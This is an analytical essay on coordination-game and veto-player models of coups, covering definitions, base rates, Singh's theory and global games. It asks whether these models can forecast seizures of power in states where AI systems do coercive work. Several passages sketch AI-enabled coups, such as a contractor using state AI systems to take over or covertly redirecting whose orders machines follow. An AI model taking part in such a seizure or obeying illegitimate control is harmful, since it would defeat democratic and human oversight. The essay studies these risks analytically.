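# Coordination-game and veto-player models of coups, and whether they can forecast seizures of power in automated states

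## What would a coup forecast for an automated state have to predict?

A coup is an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other state elites to remove the sitting executive. Coordination-game models of coups assume that each officer wants to end up on the winning side, so what he does depends on what he expects the others to do. Veto-player models focus on the people and bodies whose refusal would be enough to stop a seizure of power. Plotters need these veto players to acquiesce, which can be as little as standing aside. Theorists developed both kinds of model with people in mind, and it is unclear how far they apply to an automated state, meaning one in which AI systems do a substantial part of the coercive and administrative work that officials and soldiers used to do.

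A coup forecast for an automated state has to give the probability of a clearly defined event. The word "coup" covers several different events, and the historical rate depends a good deal on which of them is counted.

### What counts as a coup

In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), the political scientists Powell and Thyne compared the definitions in 14 earlier studies and settled on the one given above. It requires the target to be the chief executive, so South Vietnam's military leaders did not carry out a coup in December 1964 when they purged much of the government but left President Phan Khac Suu in place. The plotters must also belong to the state, though foreigners may help them. Iran in 1953 therefore counts, because Iranians overthrew Mosaddeq, even if the CIA backed them. The fall of Idi Amin in 1979 does not count because the Tanzanian army overthrew him.

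But the plotters do not have to be soldiers. In Senegal in 1962, Prime Minister Mamadou Dia attempted a coup and failed because too few in the military backed him. A researcher who counted only military plotters would miss this case. Powell and Thyne expect that such a researcher would also overestimate how often coups succeed, because civilians often start an attempt on their own and the military later decides whether it works.

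Attempt and success are separate events. An attempt happens when someone visibly moves to take power. In October 2000 the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, but nobody had moved, so Powell and Thyne record no attempt. They leave out plots and rumours because the press often misses them and governments have reason to invent them. An attempt succeeds if the plotters seize power and hold it for at least seven days. The Soviet plotters of 1991 deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, so their attempt counts as a failure, though it would count as a success under a two-day rule. Powell and Thyne admit that a week is somewhat arbitrary, but they prefer it to judging success by the plotters' aims, which outsiders can almost never establish.

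The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a registry at the University of Illinois, is much broader. It includes plotters from outside the government, attacks on branches other than the executive, and conspiracies thwarted before the plotters acted (Cline Center, *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup*, 2022). Under these rules, the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 was a coup attempt, which the Cline Center classes as both an attempt by the president and one by dissidents. Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues (2022), in *Forum*, object that modern scholarly definitions require a target who currently holds power, whereas the rioters wanted to keep the incumbent in office.

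For an automated state, this choice of definition could decide whether a forecast came true. Suppose the owner of a company that maintains the state's AI systems used them to take over the government. Powell and Thyne would not count this as a coup, because the owner is not part of the state apparatus. The Cline Center would probably classify it as a dissident coup, a category whose initiators can include business owners. The word "overt" is also hard to apply, because if someone quietly changed whose instructions the machines follow, observers might see no attempt they could date until the machines acted. Powell and Thyne's narrower definition is still better for forecasting, since observers can usually agree on whether the event took place, but a forecaster who uses it should say that it leaves out these cases.

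### Leaders who seize power from above

In a self-coup, a leader who holds office legally tries to keep or extend power by illegal means. This is close to the oldest sense of "coup". Powell, Ben Hammou and their co-authors trace that sense to the French scholar Gabriel Naudé, who in 1639 applied the word to the extraordinary acts of princes. They find that it came to mean an attack on the ruler after the French Revolution.

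Modern data sets mostly keep self-coups separate from other coups. In Syria in 1962, Khaled el-Azm became premier through a vote of confidence, then dissolved parliament and began to rule by decree. Powell and Thyne exclude this episode, one of a group of 52 self-coups they leave out, because the leader himself seized the power. Another widely used list, from the Center for Systemic Peace, also does not count "auto-coups" as coups (*Coup Data Codebook 2018*, 2018). A forecast based on either list therefore covers only attacks on the leader. In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) reviewed eight international data sets, found large discrepancies among them, and verified 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022.

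John Chin and Joe Wright, who work on the Colpus data set of coup types, reported in Asia Times in December 2024 that about half of ordinary coup attempts succeed, compared with more than four in five self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders. They had found 46 such self-coup attempts since 1945, a third of them in the past decade. Their count excludes some power grabs, such as Evo Morales's escape from Bolivia's term limits in 2017, because the courts approved it.

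The most recent of the 46 took place in South Korea and failed. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and used troops against the National Assembly. Within hours, all 190 members present, including 18 from his own party, voted to end martial law. Analysts at GIGA, a German institute for area studies, say scholars generally agree that a self-coup needs at least tacit support from the security sector. Yoon had some support from loyalists in important commands, and the analysts think a less amateurish attempt might have worked. For an automated state, the self-coup may well be the more important of the two events, because a sitting leader can already give lawful orders to the state's machines.

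The same episode shows why "automated state" needs a strict reading. South Korea in 2024 was heavily computerised, but human soldiers went to the Assembly, human legislators voted to lift martial law, and AI systems did no substantial part of the coercive work. If computerisation were enough to make a state automated, this episode would count as a self-coup in an automated state. Under the definition above, there have been no coups or self-coups in automated states.

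### Base rates

Powell and Thyne began with 2,141 alleged coups from earlier lists and discarded many of them, including 171 for which they found no evidence that anything had happened, 167 that involved no overt move, and 153 that were rebel or insurgent fighting. They ended with 457 attempts in 94 states between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded.

The Cline Center's latest release covers 1945 to early 2026 and contains 1,161 events: 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Two years earlier, the center listed 1,000 events. Little of that growth comes from new coups. According to the center's version history, 66 of the 161 additions are events that Powell and Thyne had discarded, and 47 come from Colpus. The coders also moved a Brazilian case of December 2022 from attempts to conspiracies.

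The most useful figures for a forecast come from *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* by Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), because they also cover years without a coup event. The paper groups Cline Center data for 1950 to 2021 by country-year (one country observed for one year) and merges multiple events in the same country-year into one. Of 10,764 country-years, 9,925 had no coup event and 839 had one, of which 463 failed and 376 succeeded. Some of the 839 are presumably self-coups, since the Cline Center's definition includes them.

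Some of the 463 failures that Baker and colleagues treat as attempts must be plots that were never carried out, because the Cline Center's latest and largest release lists only 408 failed attempts. The likely ones are the 198 that Baker and colleagues label "weak" because the data describe them as conspiratorial. No successful coup carries that label. The last two rows below show how the percentages change when these 198 are removed. Apart from Powell and Thyne's own 49.7%, the percentages are illustrations calculated from the published counts, not published estimates of coup risk.

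| Source and period | What counts as an attempt | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Powell and Thyne, 1950–2010 | Overt moves by state elites | 457 | 227 | 49.7% |
| Cline Center, 1945–early 2026 | All events, with conspiracies | 1,161 | 472 | 40.7% |
| Same | Without conspiracies | 880 | 472 | 53.6% |
| Baker and colleagues, 1950–2021 (country-years) | All events | 839 | 376 | 44.8% |
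| Same | Without the 198 "weak" failures | 641 | 376 | 58.7% |

### Three probabilities

A forecaster could mean three different things by the risk of a coup. There is the chance that someone launches an attempt in a given year, P(A). There is the chance that an attempt works once someone has launched it, P(S | A). And there is the chance of a successful seizure, which is the product of the two:

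P(A and S) = P(A) × P(S | A)

For illustration, counting all 839 events in the country-year data gives 0.078 attempts per country-year and a success rate of 0.448, while excluding the 198 probable plots gives 0.060 and 0.587. Both pairs multiply to about 0.035 successful coups per country-year, because plots that are never launched add no successes. Disputes over what counts as an attempt therefore have little effect on the estimated rate of successful coups but a large effect on the estimated success rate of attempts. The 3.5% rate is an average over seven decades and very different countries, so it is a poor guess for any particular state.

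The frequency of coup attempts and their success rate have also changed differently over time. Powell and Thyne find that attempts peaked in the mid-1960s and have fallen since. The success rate averaged 48% over the whole period they study but rose towards the end, when 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded. Baker and colleagues, with data to 2021, see a modest recent decline in frequency and a fairly stable success rate.

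The factors are also not independent. People who expect to fail mostly do not try, as Chin and Wright note of presidents who contemplate a self-coup, so the historical success rate describes attempts that somebody thought worth launching. Anything that changes the odds of success will change who tries. In an invented example, a government replaces its palace guard with machines, and attempts fall from 6% of years to 3% while their success rate rises from 40% to 80%. The yearly chance of a successful seizure is 2.4% before and after, so a forecaster who reported only that figure would miss that an attempt, once launched, had become very hard to stop.

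### Why use a model of the mechanism at all

Most statistical work on coups uses reduced-form models, which link country traits to coups without modelling anyone's choices. A forecaster can use these models to identify countries that resemble those that had coups in the past. In the data that Baker and colleagues assembled, the last regime change was on average 5.7 years earlier in country-years with a successful coup, and 16.9 years earlier in those with no coup. The economy was shrinking by about 2% a year in the first group and growing by about 2% in the second. A forecaster can therefore rate a young regime in a slump as a worse risk than an old one in a boom without a theory of how officers behave.

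A structural model's parameters come from a theory of how people choose, and include things like what participants gain if the coup succeeds or how well they can judge the regime's strength. The forecaster can change one parameter, hold the rest fixed and work out what follows. For example, Baker and colleagues point out that the long decline in coup attempts could be due to stronger regimes, weaker incentives to rebel, or changes in what people know or how they coordinate. A reduced-form model can track the decline without separating these explanations. Baker and colleagues built a structural model and fitted it to the coup record partly to tell them apart.

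The distinction matters for automated states because there are no past cases to compare them with, though it may hardly matter for next year's forecast about an ordinary country. A reduced-form model given the income, growth and regime age of a rich, stable country whose security forces are mostly machines will output the risk for rich, stable countries with human security forces, because no variable in the data records the difference. Forecasters need to take something more general than a list of country traits from the historical record, and a mechanism is the obvious candidate. If coups succeed when enough armed people expect one another to join, a forecaster can at least ask what happens when machines replace half of those people.

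The mechanism may not carry over either. Scholars derived it from the behavior of human officers, who can lose their careers, their freedom or their lives for backing the losing side. An AI system in a guard post may have nothing comparable at stake. It may follow whoever controls it, in which case it has no decision to coordinate with anyone. A structural model would still produce a forecast for such a state, but that forecast could be as wrong as the reduced-form one. The theory seems most likely to hold for the remaining human commanders, who still have to guess what the other commanders will do, and it is much less clear that it applies to the posts that machines have taken over.

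## Why does an officer join a coup or stay out?

Most of the officers who decide whether a coup works had no part in planning it. They learn that troops are moving in the capital and have to choose a side without knowing what other commanders will do. *Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, builds a theory of coups around that choice. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), the host asked what taking control of a country involves, and Davidson pointed him to Singh's book.

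### Battles, elections and coordination

Singh set his theory against two older views. One comes from Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook*, which treated a coup as something close to a battle. According to Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), this view holds that secrecy, speed and tactical skill decide the outcome, so the more competent side tends to win. Singh objects that both sides want to govern the country afterwards, so they avoid a fight that would ruin it, and the losing side usually surrenders or flees. Officers also told him that they would not sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause, according to *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, political scientist Beth Rabinowitz's review in The Strategy Bridge. That would help explain why most coups kill few people.

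The other view treats a coup as a violent election, in which officers back the side they agree with. Orbach, who wrote a book on the July 1944 plot against Hitler, recalls a historian calling the plot the last ballot in Nazi Germany, in which only generals voted and almost all chose Hitler. But most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. Singh also cites Hugo Chávez's coup attempt in Venezuela, which had wide support but failed, he argues, because the plotters' message was garbled.

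Singh thinks officers mostly back whichever side they expect other officers to back. If so, a coup can succeed or fail regardless of how popular it is, and the weaker side can win if enough people believe it is stronger.

### A game with two officers

Suppose, for example, that colonels A and B each command a garrison near the capital. A prefers the plotters and B prefers the government, but neither wants to fight the other. Each gets 2 points if they choose the same side, plus 1 if it is the side he prefers. If they split, their troops fight and both get 0. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from Singh. Rabinowitz identifies Singh's own game as the "battle of the sexes", the textbook name for a game in which two players want to match but disagree about which match is better.

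| | B joins the coup | B stays loyal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A joins the coup** | A gets 3, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |
| **A stays loyal** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 3 |

Suppose both officers join the coup. If A alone switched sides, his payoff would drop from 3 to 0, and if B alone switched, his would drop from 2 to 0. Neither has a reason to switch alone, so the outcome is stable. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. Both staying loyal is stable for the same reason.

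Which of the two happens depends on what each colonel expects the other to do, so the outcome can change even if their guns and opinions don't. Let p be the probability, in B's mind, that A will join. Joining is then worth 2p to B on average, and staying loyal is worth 3(1 − p), so he joins if p is above 0.6. The same calculation for A gives a threshold of 0.4. B will therefore join a coup he dislikes if he is 70% sure that A will join, and A will defend a government he dislikes if he thinks there is only a 30% chance that B will join.

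Opinions still matter because they set the thresholds. If B valued a shared defence of the government at 6 instead of 3, he would still join the coup, but only if he were at least 75% sure that A would. Only a change in the payoffs when the colonels split can rule the coup out. Suppose B would get 2.5 from resisting even if A joined, because he would rather fight than serve the plotters. He then stays loyal whatever A does, and A does best to stay loyal too, so B's conviction decides the outcome, much as in the election view. Suppose instead that A's garrison could win a fight on its own, and that doing so was worth 2.5 to him. A then joins whatever B does, and B follows, much as in the battle view.

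Singh's model therefore assumes that most officers would rather see the side they like less win than see the army split. In a review that shares the book's title, *Seizing Power*, Sutton (2016) identifies this as the assumption on which the model depends.

The table also omits the option of waiting, which officers often take. Hale (2018), in *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July*, reports that during the Turkish coup of 1960, the general at the Third Army's base in Erzurum did not commit to either side until the last moment. An officer who waits acquiesces for the time being, which may be all the plotters need.

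### Common knowledge and "making a fact"

Suppose two colonels, A and B, each privately receive a reliable report that the whole army is going over to the plotters. B has a reason to join, but he does not know whether A has seen the report. Even if he learns that A has, A may stay loyal because he does not know that B has seen it too. The report has its full effect only once it is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

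A public broadcast comes close to creating common knowledge in one step, because everyone who hears it knows that the others are hearing it too. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh said that Twitter, by contrast, is very good at spreading information but spreads it privately. He takes much of this from Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, as the political science site Good Authority notes in a review of Singh's book.

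Plotters therefore try to make success look already settled, which Singh calls "making a fact". They claim that most of the army is with them and that any resistance is minor. These claims may be false at first, but they become true if enough commanders believe them and join. On this account, plotters gain little by explaining why their cause is just, since a commander can agree and still expect them to lose.

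Commanders know that any plotter would claim to be winning. Singh argues that a message is more believable when the speaker would suffer badly if the coup failed. When a general announces in his own name that he is taking charge, people therefore infer that he expects to win. During the Turkish attempt of 2016, a newscaster read out an anonymous statement, which Singh thinks lacked credibility. A government can make its own messages more believable in the same way. In Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in military uniform to oppose a coup, and Singh credits that broadcast with defeating it.

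The Turkish plotters controlled a major television station, yet President Erdoğan still reached the public through an aide's phone. Orbach concludes that Singh's emphasis on the broadcast is a little dated, since plotters in a modern country can hardly silence every channel. That seems right about the technology, but the theory can account for the change. When both sides can claim victory in public, neither claim easily becomes common knowledge, so the theory would predict more hesitation and more failed attempts.

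### What Singh found

Singh compiled a list of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on about 300 hours of interviews with participants. Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, quotes Singh's definition of an attempt, which must involve some part of the military, police or security forces. Singh judges success by the same one-week rule as Powell and Thyne, but also requires the new government to be substantively different. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, count 238 of Singh's attempts as successful, or 50.5%, which is very close to Powell and Thyne's figure.

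Success rates vary steeply with rank. Singh sorted attempts by whether they came from the top of the military (usually generals), the middle (majors to colonels) or the bottom (captains and below, including enlisted men), and Hale reports the success rate for each group. Albrecht and colleagues later classified 477 attempts by whether the leaders already belonged to the political elite, for instance as defence minister or as a member of a ruling junta. They called all other leaders combat officers.

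| Data | Who led the attempt | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singh, 1950–2000 | Top of the military | almost 70% |
| Singh, 1950–2000 | Middle ranks | just over 40% |
| Singh, 1950–2000 | Bottom ranks | under 30% |
| Albrecht and colleagues, 1950–2017 | Elite officers | 76.4% |
| Albrecht and colleagues, 1950–2017 | Combat officers | 29% |

Many of the same coups must appear in both lists, so the second is only a partial check on the first, but it does show that the gap remains when the coding rule changes. Singh attributes the gap to senior officers' greater "soft power", the connections and standing that help them persuade others that the coup is sure to succeed.

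Singh's other main statistical finding is that coups are more likely to succeed in countries where earlier ones did. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), he says officers reason that if the last coup worked, others may back this one, so they should too. Rabinowitz is not convinced, because officers can easily blame earlier failures on the plotters' incompetence, especially if they respect the new leader. A lasting weakness in the state could also produce a run of successes. Singh's models include fixed effects, which compare each country with itself and so remove any trait that never changes, but not a weakness that comes and goes.

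The case studies are narrower, since seven of the eight come from Ghana between 1967 and 1981. Orbach wonders whether Singh's conclusions reflect conditions there more than coups in general. One of the seven is a purge that Ghana's ruler, Acheampong, carried out in 1975, which Rabinowitz says scholars do not generally count as a coup. The eighth case, from the Soviet Union, supports the theory most strongly.

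### Moscow, August 1991

In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet figures tried and failed to remove Mikhail Gorbachev, even though they seemed to have the advantage in both rank and force. All the high-level officers supported the coup, according to The Strategy Bridge, and Singh argues that the plotters had much more power than the resistance led by Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic.

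But the plotters could not silence Yeltsin. In Orbach's summary of Singh's account, Yeltsin's side ran an extensive misinformation campaign that portrayed the plotters as decrepit generals with no support, whose officers and soldiers were leaving them in great numbers. The public and the army came to believe this, and the plotters lost confidence too. They had planned to attack the parliament, but cancelled at the last moment because they were almost certain that their troops would not obey. The coup collapsed shortly afterwards.

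A commander who thinks his colleagues will carry out their orders has good reason to carry out his own. If he comes to believe that they are deserting, he has good reason to hold back, even if the report he heard is false. In the two-colonel game, this change in belief moves the officers from one stable outcome towards the other, although neither side has gained or lost any weapons.

The case is strong evidence against the battle view, because the side with far more force gave up without using it. It is weaker evidence against the election view. Soldiers might have refused to attack because they expected other soldiers to refuse, or because they were unwilling to kill fellow citizens whatever anyone else did. Only the first motive involves coordination. The plotters cancelled the attack, so nobody found out how many soldiers would have obeyed or why the rest would have refused.

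### Was it loyalty instead?

Rabinowitz finds the same ambiguity in one of Singh's Ghanaian cases, a 1967 attempt to overthrow the ruling National Liberation Council. Singh says the plotters nearly succeeded because they controlled the messaging and created a "fog of coup" that discouraged senior officers from opposing them. But he also says the attempt failed when mid-level officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested the plotters. To Rabinowitz, loyalty seems to have mattered more than coordination here, and she finds it odd that Singh uses the case to support his theory.

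The 2016 coup attempt in Turkey raises a similar doubt. The plotters tried to persuade and then force the chief of staff, Hulusi Akar, to join them, according to The Nation's *Why Turkey's Coup Failed*. He kept refusing even after they took him hostage, and other generals fought them. It is hard to describe Akar's refusal as waiting to see who would win.

Officers' own accounts are the best evidence that they do not always back the side they prefer. Singh told Democracy Paradox that officers sometimes say they backed the side that was starting to win, despite preferring the other, because they feared dragging the country into bloodshed. In Hale's account of Turkey in 1962, Colonel Talat Aydemir had the support of crucial units in the capital but backed down rather than provoke a civil war, after most of the armed forces opposed him. Coordination theory also allows for some committed loyalists.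 If a few officers arrest the plotters in plain view, everyone else learns that the coup's success is not assured, and the waverers go back to the government.

This reply makes the theory untestable if Singh's defenders can redescribe every loyal act as a bet on the government, because no failed coup could then count against it. The interviews do not settle the question. Singh says some plotters convinced him they had acted because an elected leader had become less democratic, until he learned that they had started plotting years earlier. Bystanders who say they chose stability over their own politics deserve the same caution, since that explanation makes them look good.

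Orbach raises the broader problem that shared beliefs can decide who seems likely to win. In Japan in February 1936, junior officers occupied large parts of central Tokyo, and some undecided commanders considered joining them. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the coup down. Because the army regarded him as divine, no one with influence could keep supporting the rebels. In Germany in 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler lived, so the coup collapsed once people knew he had survived.

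These cases contradict Singh's claim that ideology does not matter, but they fit the coordination game quite well. Even a Japanese general who did not revere the emperor would obey if he expected other generals to obey and they expected the same of him. Civilians may matter in the same way. Singh gives them little weight, whereas Zunes (2016) complains that most research on coups ignores civil resistance. Crowds surrounded the plotters' tanks in Turkey, and a crowd that soldiers are unwilling to fire on could change what every commander expects of the others.

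### Was it firepower instead?

Sutton points out that Singh's statistics rest on only two correlates, rank and past outcomes, and that the rank pattern could instead arise because higher-ranking officers have more hard power.

The simple version of the firepower objection, that force decides coups, looks wrong. Singh describes his middle group as the officers in charge of the fighting units. If force decided coups, these colonels should succeed about as often as generals, who have to work through them to use the same troops, but colonels do much worse. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) makes the stronger claim that the actors with the least firepower have the highest success rate.

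Habitual obedience is harder to rule out. Hale argues that coups from the top succeed because officers in the middle carry out their superiors' orders, as they always do. A colonel who follows his general out of habit is not guessing what other colonels will do, and many such colonels would produce the same gap between ranks.

Capozza argues that plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk, so the success rate reflects their own ratio of risk to reward and is a poor measure of the regimes they attack. Applied to rank, this could produce Singh's gradient without any difference in soft power. In an invented example, a general who would gain 3 from a successful coup and lose 7 from a failed one should wait until his chance of success reaches 70%. A captain who would gain 7 and lose 3 should move at 30%. If both act as soon as they reach their thresholds, generals will succeed in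 70% of their attempts and captains in 30%, even if they are equally good at coordinating.

The most useful evidence for separating these explanations would be a record, made at the time, of what each commander believed and when he chose a side. Officers are acting from loyalty if they resist while they think the coup is winning, and coordinating if they wait and then join whichever side pulls ahead, regardless of their politics. Accidents of communication could also provide evidence. If a broadcast reached some garrisons but missed others with similar arms and politics, coordination theory implies that the two groups should have behaved differently.

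To explain the rank pattern, researchers could compare generals inside the ruling circle with generals outside it. Albrecht and colleagues report that another data set lists a general among the plotters in 49 of the coups they attribute to combat officers, so there are cases to study. If outsider generals fail as often as colonels do, influence probably matters rather than formal command.

Coordination is probably a large part of why coups succeed or fail. Without it, it is hard to explain why the plotters in Moscow collapsed or why some officers back a side they dislike. The evidence so far does not show that coordination is the only cause, or how much it contributes.

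### What the game leaves out of a forecast

If Singh is right, a forecaster who knew the two colonels' payoffs exactly still could not work out how likely the coup is to succeed, because both outcomes are stable at those payoffs. The forecaster would also need to know what each colonel expects the other to do, which is more or less what the forecaster was trying to predict.

The game has a third equilibrium, in which A joins with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, so that each is indifferent between his two options. The chance that both join is then 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. This is a poor forecast because a slight shift in either colonel's expectations would give him a reason to choose one option outright. The figure also moves in the wrong direction when the government wins B over. If B's payoff from a shared defence of the government rises from 3 to 4, A has to join with probability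 0.67 to keep B indifferent, and the chance that both join rises to 27%.

A forecaster could fall back on the success rates by rank, but these are averages from past attempts, not derived from the game, and they apply only once an attempt is under way and its leaders are known. Singh offers mostly correlations for predicting whether anyone will launch an attempt. Coups are more common in poorer countries, in regimes that are neither firmly democratic nor firmly authoritarian, and in countries that have had coups before, but he says he does not know why income or regime type has this effect. Luttwak, in a passage that Anderson quotes, called coups "quite unpredictable" because they depend on the ambitions of a few well-placed individuals.

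A theorist must add an assumption that determines what officers expect of one another before a coordination model can yield a probability. Global games assume that each officer has slightly different private information about how strong the regime is.

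## How can a coordination game produce a single probability?

A global game can reduce the several equilibria of the two-colonel game to one by giving each officer slightly different private information. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced the method in 1993. Morris and Shin then applied it in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (1998) to a problem structured much like a coup, in which speculators can break a currency peg only if enough of them sell at once.

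### Two officers who are not quite sure

Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, explain the method with Carlsson and van Damme's example of two investors, which works equally well for two officers. Staying out of the coup is worth 0. Joining is worth w if the other officer joins too, and w − 1 if he does not, so w measures how attractive the coup is. When both officers know w exactly, each joins whatever the other does if w is above 1, and neither joins if w is below 0. If w is between 0 and 1, both joining and both staying out are stable.

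Now suppose that each officer has only his own estimate of w, equal to the truth plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.14. An officer whose estimate is below 0 stays out. An officer whose estimate is just above 0 knows that the other man's estimate could easily be below 0, which would leave him to act alone. Even if he assumes that the other joins at every estimate above 0, joining does not pay until his own estimate reaches 0.18. The other officer can work this out too, so neither joins below 0.18. Repeating the argument moves the bar to 0.29, then 0.36, 0.41 and 0.44, and it closes in on 0.5 without passing it. The same reasoning works downwards from 1, where joining is certain, through 0.82 and 0.71 to 0.5. (Morris and Shin give the general proof; these steps are an illustration for one size of error.)

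Only one strategy survives, a cutoff rule under which an officer joins if his estimate is above 0.5 and stays out if it is below. Morris and Shin stress that this holds however small the errors are. An officer can be almost certain that w is 0.4, and that both men would gain by joining, and still stay out. But smaller errors mean it takes more steps of reasoning to arrive at the rule. If the errors were a tenth as large, the first step would reach only 0.036 instead of 0.18. It is doubtful that anyone reasons through dozens of steps during a coup.

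For games with two players and two options, Carlsson and van Damme showed that the method selects the "risk-dominant" outcome. This is the outcome with the larger product when we multiply what each player would lose by abandoning it alone. In the two-colonel game, A would lose 3 and B would lose 2 by abandoning a joint coup, which gives 6. Joint loyalty also gives 6, so neither is risk-dominant. If the government raises B's payoff from a shared defence from 3 to 4, loyalty's product rises to 8 and the method predicts loyalty. That is more sensible than the game's mixed equilibrium, in which the same increase made the coup more likely to succeed.

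### The success threshold

With many officers, the natural source of uncertainty is the regime's strength, θ, which is the share of coercive weight that must join an attack for it to succeed. A regime with θ = 0.6 falls if officers who control at least 60% of the weight join. An officer who joins gains b if the coup succeeds and loses k if it fails, and an officer who stays out gets 0. Baker and colleagues use these payoffs for coups. They take the set-up from *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007), which presents it as a general model of attacks on a status quo.

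Each officer has a private estimate of θ and joins if the regime looks weak enough. An officer whose estimate is exactly at the threshold is indifferent between joining and staying out. The share of officers who join is therefore the share whose estimates are lower than his.

He does not know what that share is. If he has no idea whether his estimate is high or low compared with other people's, he is as likely to rank near the bottom as near the top, so he treats every level of participation between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Morris and Shin call this a Laplacian belief, after Laplace's advice to give equal weight to possibilities we cannot tell apart.

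The rest is short. If every level of participation is equally likely, the chance that at least a share θ joins is 1 − θ. A regime that needs 60% to fall therefore has, in this officer's mind, a 40% chance of falling. He is indifferent when his expected gain equals his expected loss:

b(1 − θ*) = kθ*

θ* = b / (b + k)

This θ* is the success threshold, the highest regime strength at which an attack can still succeed in equilibrium. When private errors are tiny, every officer's estimate is close to the truth, so almost everyone joins if θ is below θ* and almost no one does if it is above. If an officer gains as much from success as he loses from failure (b = k), the threshold is 0.5. If he gains three times as much as he loses (b = 3k), it is 0.75, and if he gains a third as much (b = k/3), it is 0.25.

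The threshold can be well below the regime strength that the officers could overcome by acting together. With b = k, a regime of strength 0.6 survives even if every officer would gain from its fall, because each fears that too few others will act. Universal dissatisfaction in the army is therefore not enough to predict a successful coup.

So far an officer who stood aside is no worse off when the coup wins. In practice the new rulers may dismiss or imprison him. Call this penalty d. Joining a winning coup now leaves him better off by b + d than standing aside would, and the cost of joining a losing one is still k. The threshold becomes:

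θ* = (b + d) / (b + d + k)

This is always higher than b/(b + k). If b, k and d are all equal, θ* rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Plotters who can offer little can compensate with threats. With b = 1 and k = 3, for example, a penalty of 2 raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5. Tyson and Smith (2018) show in *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability* that the adjustment is this simple because only the difference between joining and abstaining matters under each outcome, so all four payoffs reduce to a single cost between 0 and 1. The government can lower the threshold by rewarding officers who stayed out of a coup that failed. A reward of r makes joining a failed coup worse by r relative to abstaining, and if b, k, d and r are all equal, θ* returns to 0.5.

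### From the threshold to a probability

The forecaster does not know how strong the regime is either. Suppose the forecaster's best guess of θ is z, with a standard deviation of τ and a normal distribution around it. The chance that an attempt succeeds is the chance that θ lies below the threshold:

P(S | A) = Φ((θ* − z) / τ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The table applies the formula to an invented regime with z = 0.6 and τ = 0.2, so all its figures are illustrative.

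| Payoffs | θ* | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| b = k/3 | 0.25 | 4% |
| b = k | 0.50 | 31% |
| b = k, with a penalty d = k for standing aside | 0.67 | 63% |
| b = 3k | 0.75 | 77% |

Unlike the two-colonel game, this formula gives a single probability, but the result depends largely on z and τ, which the forecaster has to supply from outside the game. With b = k, raising z from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the probability from 50% to 31%, and raising it to 0.7 lowers the probability to 16%. The formula also assumes that a coup is attempted, so the probability of an attempt, P(A), has to be estimated separately.

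In the limiting case, where errors are negligible, everybody joins a coup that will win and nobody joins one that will lose, so a failed attempt has no participants. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which larger errors remove. With b = k, errors of 0.1 and no useful public information, officers join if they estimate θ below 0.5. A regime whose true strength is 0.55 then survives an attack by about 31% of the coercive weight, which looks much more like a real failed coup.

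### When public information takes over

The derivation assumed that the indifferent officer cannot guess how his estimate compares with other people's, but public knowledge helps him guess. If everyone knows that regimes of this kind usually have a strength of about 0.6, an officer whose own estimate is 0.3 will suspect that most of his colleagues have higher ones. His belief about participation is then no longer uniform, and if public knowledge is precise enough, the game again has multiple equilibria.

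Angeletos and colleagues give the exact condition. In terms of standard deviations, let σ be the error in private estimates and τ the uncertainty that remains after everyone has taken account of what is publicly known. The equilibrium is unique, whatever the public estimate, if and only if

σ ≤ √(2π) × τ², or about 2.5τ².

Because τ is squared, the condition tightens quickly as τ falls. Private errors can be as large as 0.63 if τ is 0.5, but no larger than 0.10 if τ is 0.2 (the value in the table above) and no larger than 0.025 if τ is 0.1. The method may therefore fail to give a single answer for a regime whose strength everybody knows fairly well, perhaps because its forces are few and visible.

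Public knowledge also moves the threshold while the equilibrium is still unique. For b = k, combining the officers' cutoff rule with their beliefs gives

Φ⁻¹(θ*) = (σ / τ²) × (θ* − z),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The threshold is 0.5 if private errors are negligible, but otherwise it depends on z, the public estimate. Suppose that some event lowers z from 0.6 to 0.4 and leaves τ at 0.2. The table shows an illustrative calculation, in which the forecaster knows only what is public.

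| Private error (σ) | θ* before and after | Chance of success before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligible | 0.50 → 0.50 | 31% → 69% |
| 0.04 | 0.43 → 0.57 | 20% → 80% |
| 0.08 | 0.23 → 0.77 | 3% → 97% |

The news about the regime is the same in every row. In the lower rows each officer also reacts to the others having heard the news, and the forecast swings from near-certain failure to near-certain success. The formula b/(b + k) is exact only in the top row, and nobody knows which row describes a real officer corps.

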